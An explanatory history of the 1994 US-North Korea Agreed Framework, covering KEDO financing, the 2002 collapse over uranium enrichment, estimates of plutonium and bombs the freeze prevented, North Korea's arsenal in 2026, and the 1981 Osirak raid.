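Outside the frozen facilities, inspectors resumed work in March 1996 at declared sites such as a small research reactor and about 30 places holding minor quantities of nuclear material. They had no immediate right to search undeclared sites. The Agreed Framework later collapsed over uranium enrichment, which it did not mention. It did commit North Korea to the 1991 declaration, which banned enrichment plants, but no inspector was checking whether North Korea obeyed the ban. Gallucci told senators in 1998 that secret facilities were always a risk, and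 that the agreement dealt with "a known set of facilities".

### KEDO and the cost of the deal

The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) on 9 March 1995 to supply the reactors and the oil. The European Union joined its executive board in 1997. South Korea was to build and pay for most of the reactor project, but North Korea did not want the reactors described as South Korean. In June 1995 American negotiators settled the dispute with wording that emphasized the design's American origins. Seoul objected, but Wit and colleagues thought the name was not worth losing the agreement over.

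KEDO signed a supply contract with North Korea on 15 December 1995, eight months after the Agreed Framework's target date. North Korea was to repay the cost of the reactors over many years without interest. The cost estimate rose from $4 billion to $5.2 billion, then fell to $4.6 billion when South Korea's currency lost value in the Asian financial crisis. South Korea eventually agreed to pay 70 percent and Japan about $1 billion.

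| Item | Cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Two light-water reactors | About $4.6 billion (1998 estimate) | Mainly South Korea and Japan, through a loan to North Korea |
| 1.9 million tons of oil delivered by July 1999 | $222 million | United States, about $138 million; European Union, about $51 million; others and loans for the rest |
| Storing the spent fuel | About $26 million by April 1997 | United States |
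| Removing the fuel and dismantling the old plants | Probably hundreds of millions | Nobody had agreed to pay |
| Upgrading North Korea's power grid | Up to $750 million | Nobody had agreed to pay |

The oil figures come from a GAO official's testimony to Congress, *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* (Jones 1999). The costs that had not been assigned to anyone could have caused trouble later, particularly the cost of modernizing North Korea's grid, which had to be done before the country could use the new reactors. In comments on GAO's *Implementation of the U.S./North Korean Agreed Framework on Nuclear Issues* (1997), the State Department insisted that the grid was North Korea's own problem, and that North Korea no more owed KEDO a better grid than "a commitment to pave the streets of Pyongyang". GAO's auditors replied that North Korea might still demand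 that somebody else pay.

### Why it was not a treaty

The Clinton administration made the Agreed Framework a political agreement with no legal force. GAO's *Implications of the U.S./North Korean Agreement on Nuclear Issues* (1996) accepts this description and notes that the text has no procedure for making amendments or settling disputes. In the preamble, the two governments "decided", rather than "agreed", to act. The State Department wanted to be free to stop helping North Korea if it misbehaved, and a binding promise would have limited that freedom.

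A treaty would also have needed the votes of 67 senators. The Democrats held fewer than 60 seats, and on 8 November 1994, eighteen days after the signing, the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. Because the Agreed Framework was not a treaty, the new majority could not vote it down, but Congress still controlled US spending on it.

The day before the signing, Clinton told North Korea's new leader, Kim Jong Il, that he would use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and oil (Clinton, 1994, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*). If those arrangements failed through no fault of North Korea, he would try to provide the reactors and oil from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". The Constitution required that condition, but it made the promise much weaker once Clinton's opponents controlled Congress.

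In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that he expected the United States to pay KEDO only $20 million to $30 million a year. The oil alone cost about $65 million a year in 1996 and 1997. Other governments gave much less than Christopher had hoped, and Kuwait repeatedly refused to contribute. By the spring of 1997 KEDO had bought less than a fifth of the oil due by that October, and it began 1998 with debts of $47 million. By mid-July 1998 it had delivered only 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due by 20 October.

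The oil deliveries were late, but Craig Thomas, the Republican senator who chaired the 1998 hearing, said that as far as he knew Congress had approved all the oil money Clinton requested. He suspected that the administration had deliberately given a low estimate in 1995. Rust Deming, the State Department official who testified, said the administration had been too optimistic about other countries' contributions. Thomas also suggested that officials had been reluctant to ask a hostile Congress for more. If so, Congress's opposition kept KEDO short of money even though it hadn't rejected a request.

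North Korea also had lapses. State Department officials thought it had diverted perhaps 5 percent of the oil to unauthorized uses. KEDO measured the flow into power plants but had no meters on storage tanks or trains, and North Korea's erratic electricity supply often disabled the equipment. This breach was much less serious than reprocessing spent reactor fuel would have been, because the likely diversion was small and heavy fuel oil has little military use.

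### Slow reactors and missing embassies

Work on the reactor site at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast, began in August 1997. KEDO's director, Desaix Anderson, told the Senate hearing that about 120 South Koreas were working there alongside 75 to 90 North Koreans. They had housing, a bank and a shared restaurant, even though the two Koreas were technically still at war. But KEDO's members were still negotiating who would pay for the reactors, and the main construction contract took effect only in February 2000. At the end of 2000, workers were still preparing the site.

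The delay also postponed the accounting for North Korea's past plutonium. When the two governments signed the agreement, American officials expected this accounting to begin in about 1999, but at the end of 2000 it was still years away. The slow reactor project saved the United States money, but it also left the most important inspections unfinished and North Korea's old plants intact.

Progress toward normal relations was slow as well. In January 1995 Washington lifted some restrictions, including a ban on telephone services, but held back further steps until North Korea addressed other American concerns. The liaison offices never opened. Deming said North Korea would not let the Americans supply their office across the demilitarized zone, which made it too expensive to run. North Korea complained that the United States had kept economic sanctions largely in place.

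In a March 2003 FRONTLINE interview, Robert Gallucci distinguished the "hard" parts of the deal from the political ones. He thought both sides had generally kept their commitments on the hard parts: North Korea maintained the freeze, while the United States and its partners supplied the oil and started building the reactors. He conceded that North Korea got less from the political opening than it had expected, but denied that this broke any specific promise. This is mostly fair, though the agreement did require both governments to reduce trade barriers within three months, without saying by how much.

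North Korea used the late oil deliveries to pressure Washington. In May 1998 its foreign ministry warned that more "empty words" would have "unpredictably serious" consequences, and it began maintenance at the reprocessing plant. Deming said the work took place under IAEA supervision and did not violate the freeze. North Korea could thus remind the United States that it might resume reprocessing. Oil deliveries became more regular afterward, helped by lower prices and larger contributions.

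### Did the agreement reward blackmail?

Critics said that North Korea had threatened to make bombs and received oil and reactors in return for stopping. They also argued that the deal let North Korea renegotiate its obligations under the NPT, since no other member could put off answering inspectors' questions for years. They warned that other governments might learn they could gain more by breaking the treaty than by obeying it.

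Clinton's officials answered that North Korea had accepted more than the NPT required, since it promised to give up its gas-graphite reactors and reprocessing. This answers only part of the charge, because the United States was also rewarding North Korea for keeping its old promise to cooperate with inspectors, and letting it do so late. Bartholomew had opposed that kind of reward in 1991.

Gallucci told Frontline that he used to ask senators who disliked the deal what they would have done instead. Most wanted to give less and get more, but had no clear plan for what to do if North Korea refused. Senator John McCain, a Republican, said he would have used force if necessary. Gallucci thought this imprudent but respected McCain for acknowledging what rejecting the deal could require.

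The reactors and ten years of oil would have cost about $5.3 billion, less than a tenth of the $61 billion the Pentagon had expected the United States to spend in the first ninety days of a war. On money alone, the deal was cheaper than any alternative with more than about a one-in-eleven chance of leading to that war. Counting the people who would have died makes the case for the deal much stronger. But this comparison would not persuade a critic who thinks North Korea would have backed down under sanctions without fighting.

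Wit, Poneman and Gallucci argue in *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis* that cheating would not necessarily make the deal a mistake. They think a government should prefer an agreement that helps it every day the other side complies and does not leave it much worse off if the other side cheats. The early stages of the Agreed Framework met that test, since the oil was cheap and each year of the freeze prevented new plutonium production. Their argument is a weaker answer to the worry about precedent, because a deal can make one country safer from North Korea while encouraging others to copy North Korea.

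North Korea did later ask for more payments. It sought compensation for ending missile exports and, in 1998, hundreds of millions of dollars for letting Americans visit a suspicious site. Perry's later policy review rejected paying cash for missile restraint because it would "encourage the DPRK to further blackmail", but Perry still supported the Agreed Framework. The two positions are hard to reconcile in principle, since the Framework also rewarded restraint, with oil and reactors. But the Framework had already stopped plutonium production, and abandoning it would have let production resume.

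### Kumchang-ri and the missile over Japan

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. American intelligence analysts feared it might hold a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage Taepodong rocket over Japan. It said the rocket had put a satellite into orbit, but no other country detected one.

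The Agreed Framework did not mention missiles, so the launch did not violate it. But a nuclear weapon would be far more dangerous to Japan and the United States if North Korea could deliver it by long-range missile. Japan temporarily suspended its support for the reactor project. That October, Congress still approved the full $35 million that Clinton had requested for KEDO, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*, but it required him to appoint a coordinator for North Korea policy.

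North Korea agreed in March 1999 to let Americans visit Kumchang-ri. Washington denied paying for access, though it increased food aid and offered help with growing potatoes. An American team went there in May and found a network of unfinished and mostly empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site held no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant and that the tunnels were not suited to either. A second visit in 2000 found nothing to change that conclusion.

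North Korea had months to remove equipment before the first visit, but it could not easily have changed the size and shape of the tunnels. The inspection was therefore good evidence that Kumchang-ri was not a second Yongbyon. The inspection could not show what North Korea had planned to put there, or whether the country was hiding something elsewhere. The agreement gave Americans no automatic right to visit the site, but it had given them enough contact with North Korea to arrange a visit.

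### Perry's review and the unfinished missile deal

Clinton chose Perry, who had left the Pentagon in 1997, to review his North Korea policy with Ashton Carter's help. Perry and Carter had prepared to bomb Yongbyon in 1994, but they now recommended keeping the Agreed Framework. In *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea*, Perry (1999) called restarting Yongbyon North Korea's "quickest and surest path to nuclear weapons". He thought Washington should add to the agreement rather than replace it.

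Perry considered continuing the existing policy, which had served American security well, but rejected this because he doubted it could last. Another long-range missile test might destroy support for the agreement in Washington or Tokyo, and North Korea might then restart the reactor. He also rejected trying to undermine the regime, which would take longer than North Korea needed to build weapons and might cause a war. Pushing the regime to reform had a similar drawback, because its leaders would probably see this as an attempt to overthrow them.

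Perry proposed two paths. On the first, North Korea would end its nuclear weapons work and its long-range missile program, with checks on both, while the United States eased sanctions and moved toward normal relations. On the second, if North Korea refused, the United States and its allies would contain the threat but try to preserve the freeze. He took the plan to Pyongyang in May 1999. In September North Korea suspended long-range missile tests for as long as talks continued, and Clinton announced he would relax some sanctions.

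Talks moved quickly only in the last months of Clinton's presidency. In October 2000 Jo Myong Rok, a senior North Korean officer, visited the White House, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright then met Kim Jong Il in Pyongyang. Kim offered to stop exporting missiles and stop developing longer-range ones. In return he wanted other countries to launch North Korean satellites and provide compensation, though he no longer insisted on cash.

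Negotiators met again in Malaysia in early November but did not settle how to verify the limits, what would happen to missiles North Korea already had, or how much the deal would cost. Verification was especially hard because missiles are easier to hide than reactors, and North Korea resisted intrusive inspections. Clinton considered going to Pyongyang to finish the deal, but on 28 December he announced that there was not enough time left in his term.

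## The collapse of the agreement in 2002 and its consequences

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with the plutonium freeze in place and the missile talks unfinished. During the campaign his foreign policy adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had called the Agreed Framework an attempt to bribe North Korea, though she said the agreement would be hard to discard. She thought regimes like North Korea's were "living on borrowed time" and that the United States should rely on deterrence and missile defense. Charles Pritchard, later Bush's special envoy for talks with North Korea, quotes her article in *Prelude to Crisis*, the first chapter of his memoir (Brookings, 2007).

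### Bush's review and the "axis of evil"

In March 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Bush administration would pick up where Clinton had left off. He took this back a day later, when Bush told the visiting South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, that he did not trust North Korea to keep its agreements. Kim had won the Nobel Peace Prize for engaging the North, and South Korean officials considered the meeting a humiliation.

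After finishing its policy review in June, the Bush administration offered talks without preconditions, but on more subjects than Clinton's had covered, including North Korea's conventional army. Pyongyang called the offer "hostile" because Washington had announced the agenda alone. Pritchard considered this an ordinary bargaining tactic. He also saw that the complaint had no good answer, since a country cannot prove it lacks hostile intent until the other side says it is satisfied.

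For the next year the United States kept the agreement going without trying to build on it. Powell told senators on 5 February 2002 that North Korea was keeping its commitments. A week earlier, Bush had put North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran. The speechwriter David Frum had coined an early version of the phrase to describe Iraq's links with terrorism. According to an interview quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*, Frum's book does not make clear why North Korea was added.

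In March 2002, newspapers reported that a Pentagon review had discussed using nuclear weapons in a Korean war. The United States had promised in 1994 to give formal assurances against this, so North Korea could say that Washington was abandoning the deal. Yet North Korea accepted an American offer of talks that spring. According to *Diplomacy Delayed Is Not Diplomacy Denied*, Leon Sigal's review of Pritchard's memoir for the Arms Control Association, the White House told Pritchard not to reply, and Bush ordered another policy review.

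### What American intelligence knew about enrichment

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. It needs no reactor, and an enrichment plant is much easier to hide than Yongbyon. Washington had received scattered reports of North Korean interest in enrichment, mostly involving Pakistan, since the late 1990s. The evidence in *The United States, North Korea, and the End* (Pollack, 2003), an early and careful study from the US Naval War College, is strongest for purchases. The CIA found that North Korea began seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001.

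By the summer of 2002 the intelligence agencies had concluded that North Korea had a secret enrichment program. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for "two or more nuclear weapons per year", perhaps as early as the middle of the decade. But the agencies had not found the plant, and they inferred its size and purpose largely from what North Korea was buying.

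That inference depended heavily on how good the centrifuges were. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Pollack cites the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that 1,300 good centrifuges, each producing 3 SWU a year, would take about three years to make the 60 kilograms needed for a simple uranium bomb, or about 195 SWU per kilogram. A more advanced bomb might need 25 kilograms, or roughly 4,900 SWU. Two such bombs a year would take about 3,250 centrifuges at 3 SWU each, but nearly 10,000 if each produced only 1 SWU, which one report suggested was possible.

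A former State Department official later said that North Korea had probably imported parts for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges. If it had completed them all, they could have enriched enough uranium for between one bomb every twenty months and three bombs a year. But North Korea may have lacked some essential parts, without which the centrifuges would not have worked.

American officials at first grew more certain about North Korea's highly enriched uranium (HEU) program, but their confidence later fell. In March 2003 James Kelly, the senior State Department official for East Asia, told senators that the program was probably only "months, not years" behind the plutonium one. Jeffrey Lewis's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) recounts that later CIA reports mentioned only a "goal" of building a plant, and that the one covering 2003 left the subject out. An intelligence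 official told USA Today that the CIA was "not certain there even is" a plant. In 2007 two senior officials acknowledged to Congress that the evidence was thin.

In November 2010, North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Hinge Points*, by Hecker and Serbin, describes the hall as modern and on a small industrial scale. North Korea had installed it in about eighteen months, so its engineers had probably practiced somewhere else first. The agencies had been right that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, and the doubters of 2007 had overstated their case. But a working hall in 2010 does not show that a plant was close to completion in 2002.

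### Kelly's visit to Pyongyang

Powell already knew about the enrichment finding when he met North Korea's foreign minister in Brunei on 31 July 2002, and he still wanted to move forward with talks. A month later Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, told a visiting American official that he was about to go to Pyongyang. Pollack thinks this pressed Washington to act, because Japan was a likely source of large-scale aid and North Korea might get it without facing any consequences for enrichment. A week after Koizumi's trip, the administration announced that Kelly would go too.

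Kelly visited Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October with orders not to negotiate. He told Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan, without presenting evidence, that the United States knew about the enrichment program and that North Korea had to dismantle it before relations could improve. Kim angrily denied the charge, then reported it to his superiors, who met through the night. The next day Kang Sok Ju, who had negotiated the Agreed Framework with Gallucci, delivered their response to Kelly.

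Accounts still differ on what Kang said. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) gives the American version of that autumn's events, in which Kang admitted that the program existed. North Korea says he claimed only that the country was "entitled" to nuclear weapons and to more powerful ones. Pritchard, who was in the room, concedes that there was no "precise, irrefutable statement", but says all eight members of the delegation understood Kang to be confirming the charge. They had the interpreters reconstruct his words from memory and notes. Sigal calls the admission a "fiction" and says that other Korean speakers who reviewed the record read it differently.

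The dispute over Kang's wording has probably received more attention than it deserves. A month later North Korean officials told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that they would "neither confirm nor deny" having an enrichment program before Bush took office. They never denied seeking one, though a government that had bought nothing would have had every reason to say so.

Kang also offered that North Korea would address American concerns about enrichment if the United States recognized its sovereignty, promised not to attack it and stopped hindering its economy. Kelly confirmed on 19 October that Kang had suggested something along these lines. Accepting the offer as it stood would have been a large gamble because it required the United States to act first. But it was an opening bid, and Kelly had no authority to respond to it.

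### From the oil cutoff to leaving the treaty

The State Department disclosed the meeting on 16 October, a few hours after Bush signed the congressional resolution authorizing war with Iraq. Officials then argued in the newspapers over whether the Agreed Framework was dead. In November the United States, South Korea and Japan agreed to stop sending oil to North Korea.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
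| Mid-November 2002 | The United States and its allies halt oil deliveries |
| A week later | North Korea declares that the agreement has collapsed |
| 29 November | The IAEA's board urges North Korea to comply with its obligations |
| 12 December | North Korea announces that it will restart its reactor and resume building the larger ones |
| 21 to 24 December | North Korea removes or disables seals and cameras at Yongbyon |
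| 27 December | North Korea orders the inspectors out |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea withdraws from the NPT |

North Korea blamed an energy shortage. The oil had supplied about 8 percent of its electricity in 2000, according to the energy analyst Peter Hayes, whom Pollack quotes. Losing the oil would hurt a poor country, but the small reactor could replace very little of that electricity. Hayes thought North Korea had always treated the oil mainly as a test of American intentions, which better explains the strength of its reaction.

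North Korea claimed its withdrawal took effect immediately, because it had suspended its 1993 notice with only a day left to run. It said it had "no intention to make nuclear weapons" and offered to prove this to the Americans if they ended their hostile policy. Pollack suspects Pyongyang had planned these steps well in advance, given how quickly and smoothly it carried them out. He thinks it might eventually have restarted the reactor anyway, but the oil cutoff gave it a much better excuse.

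### Why the United States invaded Iraq instead

By January 2003 North Korea had expelled international inspectors and was loading fresh fuel into its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. Iraq had let inspectors back in, and they had found no nuclear program. The United States invaded Iraq in March but did not attack the reactor at Yongbyon.

Administration officials said they treated Iraq and North Korea differently because Iraq had used chemical weapons and was defying Security Council resolutions, while North Korea had done neither and had no known current links to terrorists. They also argued that North Korea's neighbors, above all China, could put pressure on it. These arguments explain why the administration wanted to confront Iraq, but they do little to explain why it accepted a faster-moving nuclear program in North Korea.

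Pollack found better reasons in arguments that officials made less often. The United States did not want a second major war while it was preparing for one in Iraq. Its planners saw no way to eliminate North Korea's nuclear potential with air strikes, and they expected that even a strike limited to the reprocessing plant would probably lead North Korea to attack South Korea and cause a crisis with Seoul. Some officials also thought that a few North Korean bombs would not change the military balance, and that the regime might collapse if the United States waited. Rice had expressed a similar view in 2000.

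A strike would also have achieved less than in 1994. Nobody knew where the enrichment equipment was, so bombing Yongbyon would have left the program that had started the crisis untouched. The spent fuel was still in its pond in January, but American technicians had packed the rods into canisters since 1994, which probably made them easier to move. South Korea had just elected Roh Moo-hyun, who was openly unhappy with Bush's policy. Perry said in Frontline's *The Debate Over How to Deal with North Korea* that a credible threat of force required at least South Korea's agreement, and that the allies were "quite far" from agreeing.

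Even people willing to consider force did not call for an attack. Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon adviser, told Frontline that if China would not help, the alternative was to do what Israel had done to Iraq's reactor in 1981, but added that he had not concluded that the United States should attack. Ashton Carter, who still favored running large risks to stop the program, answered "No" when PBS asked whether the United States should consider striking at that point. Stephen Bosworth, a former ambassador to Seoul, said there was no acceptable military option.

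In 1994 the United States had held back from bombing and made North Korea an offer. In 2003 the Bush administration rejected both bombing and bilateral bargaining, and North Korea had the months it needed to process the fuel.

### From the storage pond to a nuclear test

North Korea reprocessed the roughly 8,000 stored rods in 2003. In January 2004 it invited Hecker to Yongbyon, where he saw that the storage pond was empty. The director of the complex then let him hold a sealed glass jar of newly made plutonium so that he could feel whether it was warm, as plutonium is. The visit could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated or whether it had built a bomb, but it did show that the plutonium the freeze had locked up for eight years was no longer in the rods.

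The administration eventually agreed to talks that included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. In September 2005 these "six-party talks" produced a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons. The deal was in trouble within days. Washington issued its own statement, which Hecker and Serbin say backed away from key provisions, and a US Treasury investigation of a bank in Macau led other banks to freeze North Korean accounts. North Korea left the talks, tested seven missiles in July 2006 and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October.

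The explosion was much smaller than the four kilotons North Korea had aimed for, but it changed American policy. Bush soon accepted direct talks, and in 2007 North Korea began disabling Yongbyon in return for oil and other concessions. Hecker visited twice to check the work and judged it real, though North Korea could reverse it in less than a year. That deal also failed, largely over how to verify North Korea's nuclear declaration. In 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again and carried out a second, successful test.

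### Did North Korea cheat, or did Washington throw the deal away?

One reading is that North Korea cheated from the start. Perle told *Frontline* that it had been secretly violating the deal while Washington was still deciding whether to keep paying "blackmail". Gallucci, who negotiated the agreement, also believes that North Korea cheated, but he told *Frontline* that the deal was still a success. In *The U.S. Failure to Disarm North Korea* (2025), he writes that the North "constantly and secretly" worked toward a weapons capability while it negotiated.

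The dates support part of this argument. Even Sigal, who blames Washington for most of what went wrong, says that North Korea began acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan in 1998, when Clinton was president and the oil was still arriving. Supporters of the deal were also too ready to dismiss the evidence. The Washington Times (2026), discussing a book by Fleitz, a critic of the negotiations, reports that the American negotiator Christopher Hill joked in 2008 about people who imagined enrichment going on behind a secret door. Hecker saw North Korea's enrichment centrifuges when he toured the hall that housed them in 2010.

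North Korea left spent fuel containing about 25 kilograms of plutonium in a pond under IAEA seals for eight years. A government that had never meant to keep the agreement would have had little reason to give up its quickest route to a bomb while it began a slower one, uranium enrichment.

Uranium enrichment violated the Agreed Framework less clearly than Perle suggests. The agreement ruled it out only indirectly, through the 1991 declaration with South Korea, and as Pollack points out, North Korea had no working enrichment plant in 2002. He thinks North Korea may partly have wanted fuel for the promised light-water reactors, which need uranium enriched to only about 4 percent. *Did North Korea Cheat* argues that the Bush administration blurred the difference between such fuel and weapons material. But secretly buying thousands of centrifuges from a country that had used the technology to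 build bombs was at the least a serious breach of the deal's purpose.

Joel Wit, who helped run the Agreed Framework at the State Department, argues the opposite in his 2025 book *Fallout*, that Washington threw away a working freeze. 38 North's review, *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025), summarizes his view as a history of missed opportunities in which Bush killed the deal. Hecker calls the October 2002 decision the first of several "hinge points", moments when Washington made a bad choice because it had not weighed the technical risks. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* argues that enrichment would take about a decade to become a real threat, but plutonium took only a few years.

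The order of events supports this view, since North Korea removed the seals only after the oil shipments stopped. The administration could have continued the shipments while demanding answers on enrichment. Another year of oil would have cost roughly $100 million, and the inspectors would have stayed.

It is less certain that this would have worked for long. North Korea had warned since early 2001 that it might leave the deal over delays to the reactors, and the 2003 target date was about to pass when the first concrete had only just been poured. Congress might also have refused to pay for oil once it learned about the centrifuges. A critical review of *Fallout* in The Washington Times (2026) faults Wit for not telling readers what the North Korean envoy reportedly said in 2002. But Wit does put some of the blame on North Korea. Sino-NK's *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026) quotes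 him as saying that the country's own behavior created a "negative feedback loop" of distrust.

A third reading is that both sides hedged. Hecker and Serbin argue that North Korea followed a "dual-track strategy" of seeking better relations with the United States while keeping the means to build weapons until relations improved. The United States hedged by making a political promise instead of a treaty, keeping most sanctions and letting the expensive reactors fall years behind schedule. Each precaution was sensible on its own, but it gave the other government a reason to take more.

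If North Korea was hedging, its nuclear work should have sped up when American promises looked weaker. The timing of its purchases roughly fits. The first came around 1998, when oil deliveries were badly late, and the large ones came in 2001, after Bush had broken off Clinton's talks. But purchases that large take time to arrange, so North Korea may have decided on them in 2000, when relations were at their warmest.

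Hedging seems to best explain why each government could accuse the other of bad faith by 2002, though it does not explain why the freeze ended that winter. North Korea had created the problem by buying centrifuges, but the United States chose to stop the oil shipments with nothing to replace them. That decision turned a dispute about a future uranium plant into the loss of an existing plutonium freeze.

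### How many bombs did the freeze prevent?

The freeze did not affect the plutonium, enough for one or two bombs, that North Korea may already have separated. The CIA described this material inconsistently. In late 2001 and 2002 its reports referred to one or two finished weapons, but in January 2003 it went back to saying that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for them. Lewis (2004), in *North Korea … after further review*, warns against confusing this earlier plutonium with what North Korea separated after 2002, a mistake news reports often made.

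The CIA estimated that during the years of the freeze, the two unfinished reactors could together have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than forty bombs at 6 kilograms each. A 200-megawatt reactor and an 800-megawatt one would make about 263 kilograms a year, close to the CIA's figure, if both ran 80 percent of the time on short fuel cycles and produced 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day.

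But North Korea could not have extracted that much plutonium. At the speed Albright estimated, its one working reprocessing line could separate at most 60 to 90 kilograms a year from fuel like that removed in 1994. The large reactor at Taechon would have been of little use for weapons until North Korea finished a second line, so the estimates below leave it out.

The estimates cover 1995 to 2002 and assume that North Korea would have reprocessed the 25 kilograms of plutonium in the pond, kept the small reactor running and made no other deal. They differ on how well the reactors would have run and when, if ever, North Korea would have finished the larger one at Yongbyon. Some of the plutonium would still have been in the reactors at the end of 2002.

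| Assumption | Small reactor | Larger Yongbyon reactor | With the stored fuel | Bombs at 6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor runs 40% of the time; larger one never finished | 26 kg | 0 | 51 kg | 8 |
| Small reactor runs 60%; larger one runs 50% from 1999 | 39 kg | 131 kg | 196 kg | 32 |
| Both run 80%; larger one starts in 1997 | 53 kg | 315 kg | 393 kg | 65 |

The first row is close to a minimum, since it assumes the small reactor ran no better than it had before 1994. The last row is unlikely. North Korea by its own account still lacked half the graphite for the larger reactor, and a famine in the mid-1990s may have killed as many as 2.5 million people, although many estimates are much lower. The most reasonable guess seems to be between the first two rows, or roughly 10 to 30 bombs.

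The freeze delayed the four bombs from the stored fuel by about eight years but did not prevent them, because North Korea recovered that fuel in 2003. It appears to have prevented the bombs expected from the larger reactors. North Korea announced in December 2002 that it would resume building them but never finished either one, probably because they had decayed too badly during the freeze. Sigal estimates that by 2006 North Korea had enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs, about the number in the first row for 2002. The freeze may also have pushed North Korea toward enriching uranium by closing off the plutonium route, and any uranium bombs it made for that reason count against the freeze.

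### North Korea's arsenal and its terms in 2026

Hecker and Serbin put the arsenal at 30 to 50 weapons in 2021. Recent figures are higher but vary widely. In August 2026 President Donald Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. The next day South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ahn later attributed this estimate to a private research institute, so it is not an official South Korean count.

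Estimates of North Korea's arsenal depend heavily on its uranium, which outsiders can measure much less accurately than plutonium from a reactor they can watch by satellite. The estimates also tend to count the bombs North Korea could make from its material, which may be more than it has assembled. *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (Van Diepen, 2026) reports that uranium production is growing.

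Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, no longer offers to trade the program away. He met Trump three times in 2018 and 2019, but their talks failed over how much of the program he would give up and how many sanctions Trump would lift. In a speech in February 2026, he said that the two countries could coexist if the United States accepted North Korea's nuclear weapons, and otherwise faced "eternal confrontation". According to Press TV's *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump's ‘outreach’ amid Washington’s refusal* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, American officials handed a letter from Trump to a North Korean diplomat outside the country's UN mission in New York, and the diplomat later returned it unopened. Another attempt to arrange a meeting, during Trump's autumn trip to Asia, failed because Kim set conditions that Washington would not accept.

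The American position has been softening, though not consistently. In June the State Department still described its goal as "complete" denuclearization (The Korea Times, *US open to dialogue with N. Korea, committed to complete denuclearization*, 2026). By August the department had left denuclearization out of its account of a call with South Korea's foreign minister (Park, *North Korea denuclearization missing from US readout*, 2026). The Journal reported that the administration had considered formally ending the Korean War and negotiating limits on nuclear and missile tests without explicitly demanding disarmament. Gallucci had argued in 2025 that the United States would be prudent not to open talks with that demand but unwise to give up the goal, because South Korea and Japan might then reconsider their decisions not to build nuclear weapons.

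North Korea needs a deal less than it did in 1994. It signed a defense pact with Russia in 2024, and *Kim’s Second Byungjin* (Seiler, 2026) describes a strategy of expanding the arsenal while seeking normal relations with countries willing to tolerate it. On 4 November Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said there was no need to sit down with the United States while it kept up its confrontational policy, according to *«Нет необходимости садиться за стол»* (2026), from the Russian outlet Life.ru. Three weeks later state media showed Kim Jong Un on his most significant inspection of nuclear warheads since 2023. He may have been indicating what kind of arms control talks he would accept, according to *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026).

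## Nuclear programs that were attacked: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks by governments since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway in the Second World War, took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Three cases are closer to the choice Clinton faced in 1994. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants, and eight months later they went to war with Iran.

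### Israel's raid on Osirak, 1981

France sold Iraq the Osirak reactor in the mid-1970s and built it at Tuwaitha, a research center outside Baghdad. The reactor was designed to produce about 40 megawatts of heat, more than the small reactor at Yongbyon, but it was a much less convenient source of plutonium. Its fuel was highly enriched uranium, which contains little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. To make much plutonium, Iraqi technicians would have had to place natural uranium around the core, where French staff and IAEA inspectors might notice it, and then reprocess it.

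Israel had reason to be suspicious. Iraq had bought far more uranium than its research seemed to need, along with Italian laboratory equipment that could reprocess small amounts of fuel. After the raid, Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who had resigned, told American senators that the agency's inspections would probably miss a secret plutonium effort. But the reactor had not started, and Iraq depended on France for fuel and had no bomb design or large reprocessing plant.

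Israel knew where Iraq's reactor was and how it was built. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government expected it to start operating within months, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs and wrecked the reactor in about two minutes. Ten Iraqis and a French engineer died.

Begin's ministers worried about losing pilots, angering Washington and damaging a two-year-old peace treaty with Egypt. They had less reason to fear Iraq's army, which was fighting Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel. Iraq did not retaliate. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the United States withheld some fighter aircraft from Israel for a few months.

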